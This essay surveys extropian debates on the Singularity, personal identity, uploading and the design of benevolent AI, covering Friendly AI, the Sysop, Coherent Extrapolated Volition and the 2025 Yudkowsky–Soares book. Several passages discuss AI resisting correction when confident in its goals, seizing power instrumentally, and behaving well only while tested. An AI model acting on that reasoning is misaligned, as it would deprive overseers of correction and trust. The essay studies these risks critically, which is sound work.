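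Hughes's position follows from self-direction more directly than den Otter's does. In his next post, Hughes said he preferred "self-directed decisions" to outcomes he could not know, and would rather take a growing part in higher intelligence than be deleted. He had asked Yudkowsky whether the higher intelligence might grow from within a person instead of giving orders from outside, and which he would prefer. Yudkowsky said it made no difference to him, because what mattered was that the intelligence should exist. Hughes was less absolute than den Otter, though, and agreed that if no slower path was possible, anyone who cared about their own survival should embrace a rapid Singularity.

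He also argued from certainty, less successfully. He was 99.9% sure of his own awareness and less sure of everything else, so he thought it illogical to put an unknowable Singularity above himself. But being sure that something exists doesn't make it valuable. Yudkowsky replied that he was more certain that the Second World War had happened than that superintelligence was possible, yet everyone preferred superintelligence.

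Hughes then restated the argument as a bet. Joining the Borg and growing into an Organian (another *Star Trek* species, whose members become vastly more intelligent on their own terms) might both have an infinite payoff, so he would choose the more probable one. He was right that infinite payoffs leave only the probabilities to compare, since any chance of an infinite reward, however small, has an infinite expected value. But he compared the wrong probabilities, because his near certainty that he was conscious in 1998 was no guide to his chance of becoming an Organian.

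Bostrom asked for less than either of them. In the same thread, where he was arguing with Yudkowsky about morality, he said it was good for superintelligent posthumans to exist and "also good if *we* get to become such beings". On this view, personal survival is one good among several, and people can weigh it against the others. The wish to become posthuman was common enough, and Bostrom elsewhere describes transhumanists who take active steps to raise their own chances of living long enough to do so.

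### Death forward

Den Otter refused to trust even a benevolent person with a Power's abilities, because a posthuman's ethics could change in ways no human could predict. His own ethics could change in the same way, which is a problem for his condition, but he noticed the problem only in other people. Even if he were the first to transcend, the resulting Power might no longer care about anything he had cared about. Yudkowsky told him that a Power version of him might be unidentifiable as human in origin.

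Yudkowsky thought the danger would begin early. He had spent years examining his own mind using cognitive science, and believed that the same experience would shred den Otter's personality. He thought a person could build new traits to replace the old ones if the change was gradual, but risked insanity if several things changed at once. He also mentioned patients with right-brain damage who can't move an arm, don't know it, and become angry when told. Someone whose upload had gone wrong might be just as sure that nothing was the matter.

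Chislenko's "death forward", in which improvement destroys the person, is the general form of the same problem. He considered it subjective and thought people could solve it by thinking of themselves as processes.

This argument has merit, since nobody has the body or opinions they had at six, and few adults mourn the child as dead. But a process can have any outcome, and Chislenko didn't say what would count as the end of one. He predicted that the posthuman world might belong to "teleological threads", chains of systems that create one another out of temporary parts for a series of purposes. If a person can be a chain of that kind, becoming a successor is hardly different from building one, and den Otter has no reason to prefer the first. Chislenko removes the fear of death forward mainly by asking people to want less.

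### Vinge's bacteria

Vinge also expected very long-lived people to outgrow their original selves. At the end of his 1998 replies, he attached a short essay about what minds might become, written for a British science fiction convention in 1996.

The essay begins with evolution. Vinge thought bacteria offered an older and less cruel model of it than the one most people picture, in which one creature succeeds at the expense of another and the loser dies. Bacteria don't have sex as animals do, but they exchange genetic material across such an immense range of types that the boundaries between their species almost vanish. They compete and eat one another, yet losers as well as winners often contribute genes to later solutions. Vinge compared the bacterial kingdom to a library of some 4,000 million years of solutions. When oxygen poisoned the open surface of the Earth almost 2,000 million years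 ago, the bacteria that couldn't tolerate it retreated into niches, and their methods are still available. Doctors who fight antibiotic resistance are contending with this library. Little is ever lost from it, though Vinge doubted that bacteria would ever get beyond their present limits.

His second model was the business corporation. Companies also compete mainly through knowledge, and very few people die when one fails, because the staff take their knowledge elsewhere. Unlike bacteria, companies come in every size, contain smaller units, and constantly grow or shrink.

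Vinge then imagined a worldwide network of billions of reasoning machines, many of them superhuman. Some would have recognisable identities because their links to the rest were slow, but those links would keep changing, and so would the identities. A very large mind might form to work on a hard problem, then break up into "smaller souls", perhaps of merely human size, for jobs that required moving about. The losers of a competition would still take part. People feared the posthuman era because they remembered how humans treat animals, but Vinge thought his two models fitted it better than that comparison. He admitted that such a world was still frightening because it undermines the idea of a lasting self, but it need not be cruel or a cold extinction.

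Vinge's network is the most attractive picture of a merged future that anyone in the debate offered, but it depends on what "taking part" means. An accountant survives the failure of the company she works for, whereas a bacterium that dies after passing on its genes does not survive in the bacterium that receives them. Vinge's network has no lasting individuals, so only knowledge would survive in it, much as genes do among bacteria. That would be enough for Moravec, but den Otter and Hughes would consider it their own deaths.

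Vinge had also used a merged mind in fiction, in *Marooned in Realtime*, the novel that introduced Finney to the idea of the Singularity. Its characters miss the event because they are in stasis, and they come out to find the Earth empty of people. The character who lived closest to the event hints that something like telepathy was binding everyone into a group mind. The survivors can't easily tell whether humanity has risen or died, and a person deciding in advance whether to join would know little more.

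David Brin disliked most versions of this future, including those of the priest and philosopher Teilhard de Chardin and the physicist Frank Tipler. He objected to a great being that absorbs every individual and then "proceeds to think just one thought at a time". In his novel *Earth* he tried a version in which people stay separate but also contribute to a new layer of planetary consciousness. He cheerfully admitted that this was having his cake and eating it.

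Anders Sandberg, who also wrote *We, Borg*, an essay of "speculations on hive minds", was less worried. In January 1999 he called it ironic that people so often proposed such minds, since it would probably be easier to extend individuals than to connect them. He added that human beings were already collectives of a sort, made up of semi-independent brain systems. Another member then imagined reptilian minds dreading the day when newer parts of the brain would take them over. The joke counts against the individualists only up to a point, because the lizard might have had good reason to object, even if few people would want to be a lizard again.

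### More's dissertation

The extropians had been arguing about identity for years. In December 2000, More asked in *Identity, copies, and survival* whether anybody knew how many times the subject had come up on the list since 1991. He had written his doctoral dissertation, *The Diachronic Self* (1995), on identity. Gregory Sullivan, another list member, recommended the dissertation in 1997 because identity is a central concern for any being that can radically transform itself.

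More started from the British philosopher Derek Parfit's view that a person's continued existence consists of physical and psychological links and nothing deeper, such as a soul. Psychological connectedness is how much two stages of a life share directly, in memories, intentions and desires. Psychological continuity is an unbroken chain of stages, each strongly connected to the next. An old woman may have little direct connection to the girl she was at six and still be continuous with her.

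Parfit found that this view made his own death seem less bad, because what he had feared to lose had never existed. If Parfit was right, den Otter was going to great trouble to preserve something that mattered very little. More disagreed in *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (More 2014), which he posted on his blog nearly twenty years after writing it. People once believed that living things contained a vital force. When biologists found no such force, nobody concluded that living things had never been alive. Likewise, people who stop believing in a soul still have the desires, values and projects they had always cared about.

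More also thought that philosophers had overrated memory. If a timid man with no interest in politics woke up with all of Winston Churchill's memories, he would interpret them in his own way and be little comfort to Churchill's family. But a man who lost every memory and kept his values, projects and temperament would be recognisably the same person. So More ranked memories and everyday beliefs lowest, and values and projects highest. This ranking counts heavily against Vinge's network as a form of survival, because a mind that only contributes its knowledge to others passes on the part of itself that matters least.

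### One mind, copied and altered

An invented case shows how far the accounts differ. Scanning Anna's brain destroys it, and a computer then runs an exact copy. Each year, the copy replaces a randomly chosen tenth of its current characteristics. After n years, the share of Anna's original characteristics that remains is 0.9ⁿ, or 90% after one year, 35% after ten, 12% after twenty and about 0.5% after fifty.

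If survival requires the same living body or brain, Anna died in the scanner, and the later changes happened to somebody else. This view is clear, but it has the odd implication that Anna would survive if surgeons altered her living brain a little each year until it held a completely different personality.

Almost nothing is left of Anna after fifty years, but if survival requires only psychological continuity, she is still alive, because each year's mind shares 90% with the one before. Yudkowsky would not have fully accepted this. He told den Otter that a being with no shred of his thoughts, emotions and original motivations would not be him, and that he would be as dead as if he had shot himself. Anna still has a shred of her original mind after fifty years, but she probably wouldn't after a few centuries.

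More agreed that continuity is enough for survival, even if connectedness eventually falls to zero. Copying was no obstacle either, because More (2014) required only some causal link between a person's earlier and later stages, even an indirect or abnormal one, and a scan provides that. His abstract also proposes a definition of death based on information instead of the heart or consciousness. But he then asked how much a person should care about the one who survives, and his answer depends on what changes and who changes it.

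More argued against the strict view that Anna should care about her later self only in proportion to their connectedness, which would mean caring only 12% as much after twenty years. He thought she could reasonably care far more, because she might value her life as a whole or want to grow, or because the later Anna might be closer to the person she wished to be. He compared two futures in which somebody keeps 40% of their present characteristics. In one they shed their faults and gain abilities they want, and in the other they decline. Only the first gives them extra reason to care about their later self. He also treated changes that people choose, or at least make their own, differently from changes that others force on them.

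| What happens to Anna | Same body or brain | Psychological continuity | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan and exact copy | Dead | Alive | Alive |
| Twenty years of changes she wants | Already dead | Alive | Alive, with good reason to care about the result |
| Twenty years of changes somebody forces on her, towards values she hates | Already dead | Alive | Alive, but with little reason to care |
| Replacement of everything overnight | Already dead | Dead | Dead |

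The scan raises a further problem if it leaves the first Anna unharmed. Both women are continuous with the one who entered the scanner, but they can't both be her, since they can go on to lead separate lives. The original would get little comfort from hearing that she could now die because her copy would live on.

The third row best explains what Hughes was refusing. A kind Power might keep him alive and change him slowly enough to preserve continuity, and he could still reasonably object if he had not chosen the changes. But the same row shows that he doesn't need to become a Power himself. A Power that let each person choose their own changes, at their own pace, would satisfy More's conditions. It would also satisfy Hughes if he could count on that freedom to last, but not den Otter, who would still be at its mercy.

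However, den Otter would get less from his own plan than he hoped. More conceded that it may make little sense to care about the whole of an extremely long life, because people can't conceive of what they will become. He suggested caring about the longest stretch of life that humans now know, roughly a century. A Power that thought a million times faster than a person would experience a century's worth of life in about 53 minutes.

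## The case that benevolence has to be designed

By 2001 Yudkowsky no longer expected a superintelligence to discover the right morality regardless of its design. He now thought the Singularity was neither kind nor cruel by nature. He believed the makers of the first self-improving AI would determine which it was, and whether someone like Hughes could trust a Power to leave him free.

Yudkowsky (2001) developed this view at nearly book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and don't harm them, however far it later advances beyond human intelligence. Programmers therefore can't rely for safety on the AI staying stupid or believing something false, because it may outgrow both.

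Yudkowsky took his standard of caution from engineering. An accountant planning a toll bridge should assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He therefore assumed a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, an AI with its own nanotechnology and thoughts its programmers couldn't read, and programmers who had made fundamental philosophical mistakes.

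### Motives that need not arise

Yudkowsky asked what an AI would do if somebody punched it on the nose. A person clenches their fists before thinking. A young AI might only notice that a fist had hit its nose and decide not to stand there next time. If it knew more about people, it might work out that the attacker had meant to damage it, and ask him to stop wanting that. To invent retaliation, it would have to understand that someone can be its enemy, that people hit less often when they expect to be hit back, and that hitting back would serve some goal it already had. Humans skip this reasoning because evolution gave them the reflex, a complicated mechanism that doesn't appear in a program by itself.

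He explained resentment and the lust for power in the same way. For millions of years, status in the tribe helped determine who got food and mates, so people evolved to resent a low position and to want the chief's. In his view, even selfishness is something evolution added, and a mind can exist without it. An AI could have no goals that refer to itself, so if someone pointed at it and said "Look at that!", it might turn round to see what was behind it. Such an AI could still care about everyone around it.

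People often told Yudkowsky that an AI would discover how useful motives such as retaliation are and adopt them. He answered that if retaliation is useful, the AI can retaliate when it serves its goals and refrain when it doesn't. An instinct to retaliate might make it respond 0.01% or perhaps 1% faster, but it would also make the AI retaliate when this defeated its goals, so the AI would have reason to reject the instinct.

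This is a good argument that an AI need not develop human motives, but it still might. Yudkowsky noted in a footnote that a fairly stupid AI could pick up "punch back" from human literature, or burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it. Developers have since trained leading systems on enormous amounts of human writing, so his footnote matters much more now than it did then.

Yudkowsky's example of an AI that was dangerous without malice was a traffic controller that valued only moving traffic. It might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds because its goals did not count this as bad. Likewise, an AI with no lust for power could seize it because it was useful for its other goals. Programmers therefore have to give an AI good goals as well as leave out bad ones.

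### Goals open to correction

A mind that can rewrite itself might lose its good goals, but Yudkowsky thought it would have a strong reason to keep them, because it would judge every proposed change by its current goals. Suppose an AI has an internal counter that records its successes, and it considers rewriting itself so that the counter always shows the maximum. The rewritten AI would be satisfied, but the present AI would treat the change as a fault because its current goals would be neglected. In the same way, an AI that wants to help people would not want to remove that goal.

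Unfortunately, if the programmers get the goals slightly wrong, an AI with fixed goals will resist correction as firmly as it resists damage. Yudkowsky's solution was to make the AI uncertain about its own goals. It would treat the goals it had been given as the programmers' best attempt at a description, which could be improved. It would also check what had caused a proposed change. It could accept a change that corrected a programmer's error, but not one that came from a stray burst of radiation or from tampering with its own success counter.

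A hypothetical example shows why uncertainty helps. Suppose that acting on the right goals is worth 100 and acting on the wrong ones is worth 0. Suppose also that the AI is 90% sure its goals are right, and that its programmers would pick the right ones 95% of the time.

go ahead alone: 0.90 × 100 = 90
let the programmers choose: 0.95 × 100 = 95

An AI that is unsure of its goals should let people decide whether it goes ahead. If it were certain, or even 99% sure, it would expect a better result from going ahead and would resist. Resisting does no harm if its confidence is justified, but could be disastrous if it isn't. Uncertainty keeps an AI correctable only while the AI judges its own reliability accurately.

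Yudkowsky disliked the idea of controlling an AI. He wanted what he called unity of will, where programmers give the AI the reasons for a safeguard, so that it would rebuild the safeguard if someone deleted it. For example, he thought an AI that wanted to help people would also want protection against radiation errors. But he accepted that safeguards couldn't replace good goals: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." In 2001 there was no AI to test the design on.

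### A guardian nobody could overrule

Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving AI to gain nearly absolute physical power, since nobody else could develop technology as quickly. The Sysop, which he had recommended to den Otter in 2000, was one idea of what a Friendly AI might do with that power.

In Yudkowsky's description, the Sysop is something between a wish-granting genie and a law of physics. It would control all the matter in human space. Killing, injuring or altering someone without their explicit permission would be as impossible as breaking the conservation of momentum. Otherwise people could do as they liked in their own space, and anyone who wanted to die probably could. He described the aim of Friendliness, in part, as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". According to *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a reminiscence on a personal blog, Yudkowsky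 proposed the Sysop in his first public talk, to five people at a conference around 2001.

The extropians were a difficult audience for this. *The Extropian Creed* lists opposition to "authoritarian social control" among their principles, and the Sysop would have more power than any government. Yudkowsky replied that people rightly fear concentrated power because humans evolved to abuse it, but that an AI without that tendency could have absolute physical power and never behave like a dictator. He was right to separate having power from abusing it, but this reassures people only if the AI's design has already worked.

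In March 2000 a list member writing as sayke called the idea of a Sysop "theocracy" and doubted that it would be stable. Yudkowsky replied, much as he had to den Otter, that people have no personal control over their neurons or their environment either. Nobody has complete control, but unlike neurons, a Sysop would have to decide what counts as consent.

Brian Atkins, a co-founder of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, defended the Sysop in August 2001. He argued that a single hostile creation could wipe everyone out, a danger that would grow as people became more powerful. He asked what the stable state could be "if not Sysop or total death". Sandberg answered, "Stable states are dead states." This was a fair challenge to the wish for a permanent arrangement, because it would leave a society unable to correct mistakes in its basic rules.

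Alex Bokov wanted to rely on people instead. In September 2000 he argued for an "EarthWeb", a network that would join human minds. He thought it would be easier to build than Yudkowsky's AI, friendly to human goals by definition, and possibly enough to prevent a technological disaster. Yudkowsky expected an EarthWeb to be benevolent only some of the time. Samantha Atkins, another list member, granted that human goals are not always friendly to human beings, but thought a mind built from human minds would be more likely to understand and sympathise with them. Her view has the advantage that people already knew a good deal about how humans fail, while nobody knew how a superintelligence would.

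A Sysop could protect people from everyone except itself, and some of its hardest decisions would be about whether it had permission to help. Yudkowsky quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which citizens have an absolute right to be left alone. One who goes mad may suffer for tens of thousands of years, too damaged to authorise help. In his notes, Yudkowsky asked whether such citizens hadn't seen this coming, and why they hadn't authorised help in advance. Somebody would have to answer all these questions before the Sysop took over, and nobody could overrule bad answers afterwards.

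Yudkowsky himself gave up defending the scenario in a discussion on the list in December 2001, writing, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked." In another post in the same discussion, he called it a prediction and not a decision, since the first Friendly superintelligence would judge whether anyone needed a Sysop.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

If the superintelligence was to decide, it needed a basis for its decision. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that it work out what humanity would want under better conditions.

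Yudkowsky began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's term, is what he would choose if he knew the facts. The AI would apply this idea to all of humanity and try to work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together.

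Each condition removes a different kind of mistake. More knowledge corrects Fred's choice of box, and thinking faster lets him find a simpler way to get what he wants. The third condition applies when Fred plans to murder Steve. Fred says he wants to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred, which he sincerely believes never justifies killing. If Fred were the person he wanted to be, the plan would horrify him, so the murder is not part of his volition. The last condition is there because people's values develop through contact and argument with others.

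The AI would predict all this from models of people's minds. For each person, it would track how uncertain its predictions were, how much the person's wishes contradicted one another, and how hard the result would be to explain to the person as they are now. It would then act only where the predicted wishes of many people agreed.

People's wishes would often conflict, and Yudkowsky did not want to settle this by majority vote. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%, though he gave no formula for weighing them. He also wanted it to be easier to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves placed a huge and incomprehensible value on cheesecake, the AI shouldn't make anyone eat it, though it should probably stop people from destroying it. Where wishes diverged, the AI would leave the options open.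 If humanity turned out to want nothing coherent, the project should fail visibly and harmlessly.

Yudkowsky's reason to hope for agreement was that enemies' wishes cancel out because they hate each other, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, like Gandhi, add up. This assumes that hatred has no common targets. Two hostile peoples may both despise the same small minority, in which case their wishes against it would also add up.

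He no longer favoured the rule behind the Sysop, that nobody may ever affect anyone else without consent. An infant doesn't want to become an adult, so an AI that followed only the infant's own wishes might turn the child into something strange that its parents would regard as lost. He wasn't sure the parents would be right, so he wanted humanity's volition to decide. He also argued that a collective system could later give each person complete independence, but people in a system of complete independence could never vote to end it. The first version of the AI would replace itself if people would prefer a different arrangement, or shut down if they would prefer no AI at all.

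Samantha Atkins objected that this would still be "an alien 'gift' to fix what humanity cannot", and asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would give people breathing space to grow up. He added that since humans would design and pay for it, humanity would in a sense be solving its own problem. But the humans he meant were one institute's programmers and donors, a very small part of humanity.

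Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20% of people would turn out to be kind. The other 80% might then allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent beings and torture them, or they might take away the vote of the 20%. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to prevent it by programming in a list of rights. He expected to get at least three wrong if he listed ten, and he thought that a programmer who decides the outcome has taken over the world.

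Yudkowsky's main safeguard was a possible "Last Judge", a person who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome. This brings back the power to overrule the machine, but only one person would hold it, and only until the AI was running freely. Even a good judge might choose badly, because a good future might well horrify them. Yudkowsky pointed out that the America of 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800, including most opponents of slavery. He was still revising the theory when he published it, and warned that he might scrap it entirely in 2005.

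Hughes would also have objected that the AI would obey a wiser version of him that had never existed, and that he might disagree with it. Yudkowsky accepted that a human friend who overrides Fred after Fred has heard the argument is no longer helping him, because people are too bad at prediction and too fond of meddling. He thought a superintelligence would need different precautions. But better predictions would not have solved the problem for someone who valued making his own decisions.

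### Goertzel's joyous growth

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, but *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) proposed a different goal. He wrote it three months before Yudkowsky published his new theory, so he was criticizing Friendly AI and its ideal of "humaneness", Yudkowsky's term for what humans wish they were.

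Goertzel started with the idea of filling the universe with as much happiness as possible. He saw that this might produce one endless wave of pleasure with no minds or lives left in it, so he added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Maximizing happiness and growth might still favour replacing humans, who are far from maximally happy, with better minds, so he also added choice. He called the resulting principle voluntary joyous growth: "Maximize happiness, growth and choice".

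Three quantities can't all be at their maximum at once, so the AI has to weigh them. The following scores are invented:

| Outcome | Happiness | Growth | Choice | Total with equal weights | Total with growth at 40% and the others at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans continue as they wish | 60 | 20 | 100 | 60 | 56 |
| Better minds replace them against their will | 90 | 90 | 0 | 60 | 63 |

In Goertzel's system, a small change in the weights given to happiness, growth and choice decides whether humanity survives. He admitted that choice was not an absolute commandment, and that when two beings' wishes conflict, the AI should side with the one whose choice would produce more happiness and growth. He also doubted that anyone could guarantee that people could go on living on Earth as they do now. He thought the honest course was to persuade the majority that the rewards were worth the risk.

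His main objection to Friendly AI was that it wouldn't last. He strongly suspected that an AI that repeatedly rewrote itself would lose anything as complicated and particular as humaneness. He thought a simple, abstract principle had a better chance of surviving, especially if it was an "attractor", a pattern that many different systems tend to settle into. He also distrusted human consensus. Most people consider belief in God a good part of human nature, he wrote, but he thought it ethically undesirable and didn't want to pass it on to an AI.

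Yudkowsky's theory offers an answer to the first objection, because an AI that judges changes to itself by its present goals should protect complicated goals as well as simple ones. Goertzel replied in effect that nobody knew how goals would change as an AI repeatedly rewrote itself, and he sensibly wanted to experiment on simpler systems to find out. But simplicity would also help bad principles survive. Goertzel himself described the lust for power as simple and abstract enough to persist through repeated rewriting.

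He also argued that growth is in harmony with the universe, in which the old gives way to the new. But the universe also contains plenty of decay, and a tendency in nature is no reason to approve of it. He extended this idea to a "Tao of Speciecide", in which a species recognises that its time has come and ends itself gracefully, then said he was being intentionally outrageous and didn't want this to happen.

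In practice he was more careful. He preferred an outcome he called "AI Buddha", but he was prepared to accept the alternative, "AI Big Brother", if experiments showed that self-improving AI was too dangerous. Big Brother would be a stable AI guardian that kept human life much as it is and prevented anyone from building dangerous technology.

### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

All these proposals assume that programmers can give an AI the goals they choose. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that nobody knows how to do this. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die, and they want governments to prohibit building one.

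The argument starts from how developers make modern AI. Engineers don't write its goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they can't tell from the numbers what it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sugar, a useful source of energy. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste with almost no calories. An AI trained to please its users might similarly end up wanting something that merely coincided with pleasing them during training. In 2004 Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learned to make people smile and then covered the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The two also argue that people can practise only on AIs too weak to kill them, and will have one chance to get it right with an AI that could.

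The philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-author of Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, disputed the comparison in a review of the book. Evolution had no foresight, but developers can watch an AI in many situations, including ones they design to provoke bad behaviour. They can shape a single mind throughout its training and partly inspect what happens inside it. He argued that if someone had directed human evolution with such tools, people would probably care much more about having descendants. He also thought the book relied on a sudden jump in ability without arguing for it.

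MacAskill is right that developers have far better tools than evolution had. Yudkowsky and Soares show that developers could easily fail, which is a serious reason for alarm, but this doesn't mean that failure is certain or that every failure would kill everyone. The tools may still work least well where people need them most, because an AI that knows it is being tested can behave well until the test is over. In 2001 Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that an unfriendly AI would succeed in hiding its thoughts. If abilities grow gradually, developers may catch such deception in a weaker system first. In January 2026 Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reported that Yudkowsky had met More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More online to debate the future of AI, more than twenty years after they argued about it on the list.

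## Does greater intelligence bring goodness?

If every sufficiently intelligent mind became good by itself, nobody would have to design a benevolent AI. People could build the most intelligent machine they could and rely on it to treat them well, or at least to be right if it didn't. The young Yudkowsky believed something like this, and both his early enthusiasm for the Singularity and his later readiness to accept extinction depended on this belief. Other extropians began to question the idea within weeks of his announcing "Staring Into The Singularity".

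### Valued by whom?

In December 1996, in a thread called "Singularity-worship", Yudkowsky listed questions that people could leave to smarter minds. One was whether the Powers would be ethical, and he thought the only answer anybody needed for the time being was "of course". Later that evening he explained why he didn't expect the Powers to regard people as insignificant. He attributed the fear that they would to an evolved paranoia about being replaced, which the Powers had no reason to share. He also saw no reason for a human life to be worth less once something greater existed, because the meaning of life ought to be the same for every observer.

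Damien Sullivan asked, "Value of our lives as valued by whom?" He put the value of his own life at roughly infinity and the value of a million strangers somewhat low, and supposed that each stranger would say the same from their own point of view. A Power's arrival wouldn't change what his life was worth to him, but he wanted to know what it would be worth to the Power. He added that to him, the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him.

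The chicken is an awkward example for both men. It shows that valuing its own life does little to protect a creature from something stronger that values that life differently. But a moral realist can reply that people who eat chickens are making a moral mistake, and Sullivan partly invited this reply by asking how many vegetarians were on the list.

Yudkowsky answered the same day that "of course" was the result of much thought about how minds handle goals. A person crosses the room to get a tissue, gets the tissue to blow their nose, and blows their nose to stop an itch. If a tissue is already at hand, they have no reason to cross the room. Each goal is justified by a further goal, and the chain usually ends in something that evolution or upbringing supplied without justification. A mind that questioned all its goals would notice this and look for a goal that justified itself. Yudkowsky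 called such a goal the Meaning of Life and compared it to a First Cause. He expected it to apply to every mind because it wouldn't depend on what any particular creature wanted.

But looking for a self-justifying goal doesn't mean there is one to find. A mind might trace its reasons back to a want it has no further reason for, and keep wanting it. Another critic told Yudkowsky that "self-justifying" was an empty term, since justification is a relation between two different things. Yudkowsky replied that reference is also a relation, yet some sentences refer to themselves. This fairly answers the charge of emptiness, but it doesn't show that a self-justifying goal exists. Self-referring sentences are easy to write, but nobody has found such a goal, or the reason why anything exists, which was Yudkowsky's own example of something self-justifying.

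Yudkowsky also admitted a weakness in the argument. A Power would be ethical only if the meaning it discovered could override the goals it already had, and this would depend on how it could redesign itself. Yudkowsky couldn't rule out the possibility that some Powers were not bound by ethics. He thought any Power smart enough to be a serious threat would be, but called this "just my professional opinion".

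Sullivan remained "highly unconvinced". He pointed out that Yudkowsky didn't know what the Meaning was, yet assumed a Power that found it would be ethical. Sullivan also replied "I care" to Yudkowsky's statement that, ethically speaking, he didn't care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms if human lives turned out to have no objective meaning.

### Knowing what is good and wanting to do it

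Two years later Bostrom found the weakest step in the argument. Yudkowsky had told him to leave the question of human survival to the superintelligences, because they would be "bound by the same reasoning" if it was sound.

Yudkowsky (1998) quoted Bostrom's reply on 6 December. Bostrom was not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral. He noted that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he didn't see why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He agreed that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but thought that whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on how altruistic it was.

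Yudkowsky's belief is therefore really three claims:

- Moral truths exist.
- A superintelligence would discover them.
- It would be moved to act on them.

A person can accept any of these claims without accepting the next. Bostrom thought members of the list already knew some moral truths, and he was prepared to believe that a superintelligence would work out the rest. But an anthropologist can learn the rules of a religion better than most of its followers without feeling any obligation to keep them. A superintelligence might understand human morality in the same way, and use that knowledge to predict what people would do.

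Yudkowsky made this step look easier than it is by using the word "bound". A mathematician who follows a proof is bound to accept its conclusion, because rejecting it would be a mistake. But a man who agrees that he ought to visit his mother may still stay at home without making any error of fact or logic. To justify this step, Yudkowsky would have needed to show that anyone who sincerely believes they ought to do something is moved to do it, and that this motive always outweighs any competing ones.

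All three claims have to be true, so a person can find each of them fairly plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, an 80% chance that moral truths exist, a 90% chance that a superintelligence would discover them if they do, and a 50% chance that it would act on them after discovering them. The chance that it would be good is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36, or about one in three.

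Anyone who expects the Singularity to be a gift must also assume that moral truth favours human beings. Yudkowsky's case for accepting any sacrifice didn't need this assumption, because he was prepared for humanity to lose if morality went against people. But it did assume that a superintelligence that knew what was right would do it. Otherwise, humanity might die for no good reason.

Bostrom proposed building strong moral drives into superintelligences, attached to a moral system that placed great value on human survival. Yudkowsky called this exactly the wrong answer. He asked Bostrom to define "human" and imagined an AI with too rigid a definition keeping people alive and screaming for trillions of years, forbidden to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He thought programmers' mistakes would either cancel out as the AI improved or build up into intelligent insanity. He wanted an AI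 that looked for correct answers rather than one that kept to answers chosen by its makers.

On 7 December, Bostrom replied that the makers of a superintelligence only had to give it a strong desire to live by their moral system, because it could work out how they had intended the system to apply. He thought the nightmare of endless screaming was unlikely, and that safeguards could make it even less likely, such as a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom proposed climbing aboard early, before it picked up speed, and trying to get into the driver's seat. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if people got the moral system wrong, Bostrom admitted that they might be finished.

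Bostrom was right to separate understanding an intention from caring about it. A superintelligence might know that its makers hadn't meant people to scream forever, but this would help only if it already wanted to do what they had meant. Yudkowsky saw part of the danger, which was that people could easily give an AI the wrong values. Bostrom saw another part, that giving it no values wouldn't avoid the problem.

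Bostrom also rejected extinction even if morality slightly favoured it. He wrote that people want to survive, and that it was too much to ask them to engineer their own "martyrdom". The universe has enough resources to keep a few inefficient humans who refuse to upload. He thought sparing them was wise moral insurance even on Yudkowsky's view, in case human life turned out to have great value. This is a strong reply, because a superintelligence that spared humanity by mistake would waste very little of the universe and could correct the mistake later, but if it destroyed humanity by mistake, it might never be able to undo that.

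Bostrom and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what would make a moral belief true. Bostrom allowed that people's desire to survive might be an arbitrary effect of evolution, but he didn't see why this mattered. He argued that the laws of physics may be arbitrary too, and they are no less real. He added that "moral" and "good" are words in a human language, so it is hardly surprising if their meaning relates to human concerns. Yudkowsky answered with a parody set 500 years earlier, in which somebody defends the flat Earth on the grounds that "real" and "true" are also human words.

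The parody is clever, but it assumes what Yudkowsky needed to prove. The Earth has a shape regardless of what anyone thinks, so people could be wrong about it, and sailors and astronomers could check. The dispute was about whether morality is like this. Yudkowsky didn't name any observation that could show people they had been wrong about torture.

### Could a mind reason its way out of its values?

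An AI that started with bad or trivial goals might reject them as it became more intelligent. Billy Brown, a list member who argued with Bostrom in February 1999, thought a posthuman AI would sooner or later decide that some of its fundamental values needed changing. He also worried about what less advanced machines would do with simple rules. An AI that began with the rule that harming humans is wrong might extend it to all living things, conclude that killing cows is murder, and blow up McDonald's.

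Bostrom asked what standard the AI would use to improve its values. If it used some deeper value, that value was the fundamental one and hadn't changed. He accepted that fundamental values can change in other ways, as people's do at puberty, but those changes don't come from considering arguments for them.

Bostrom explained what he meant with an imaginary robot called RatioBot, which lives on a computer screen. RatioBot has a list that assigns a numerical value to every possible state of its world. A module simulates every sequence of up to ten moves, and RatioBot carries out the one that leads to the most valuable state it can reach. He then imagined RatioBotII, which is slightly smarter and can plan beyond ten moves by setting itself intermediate goals.

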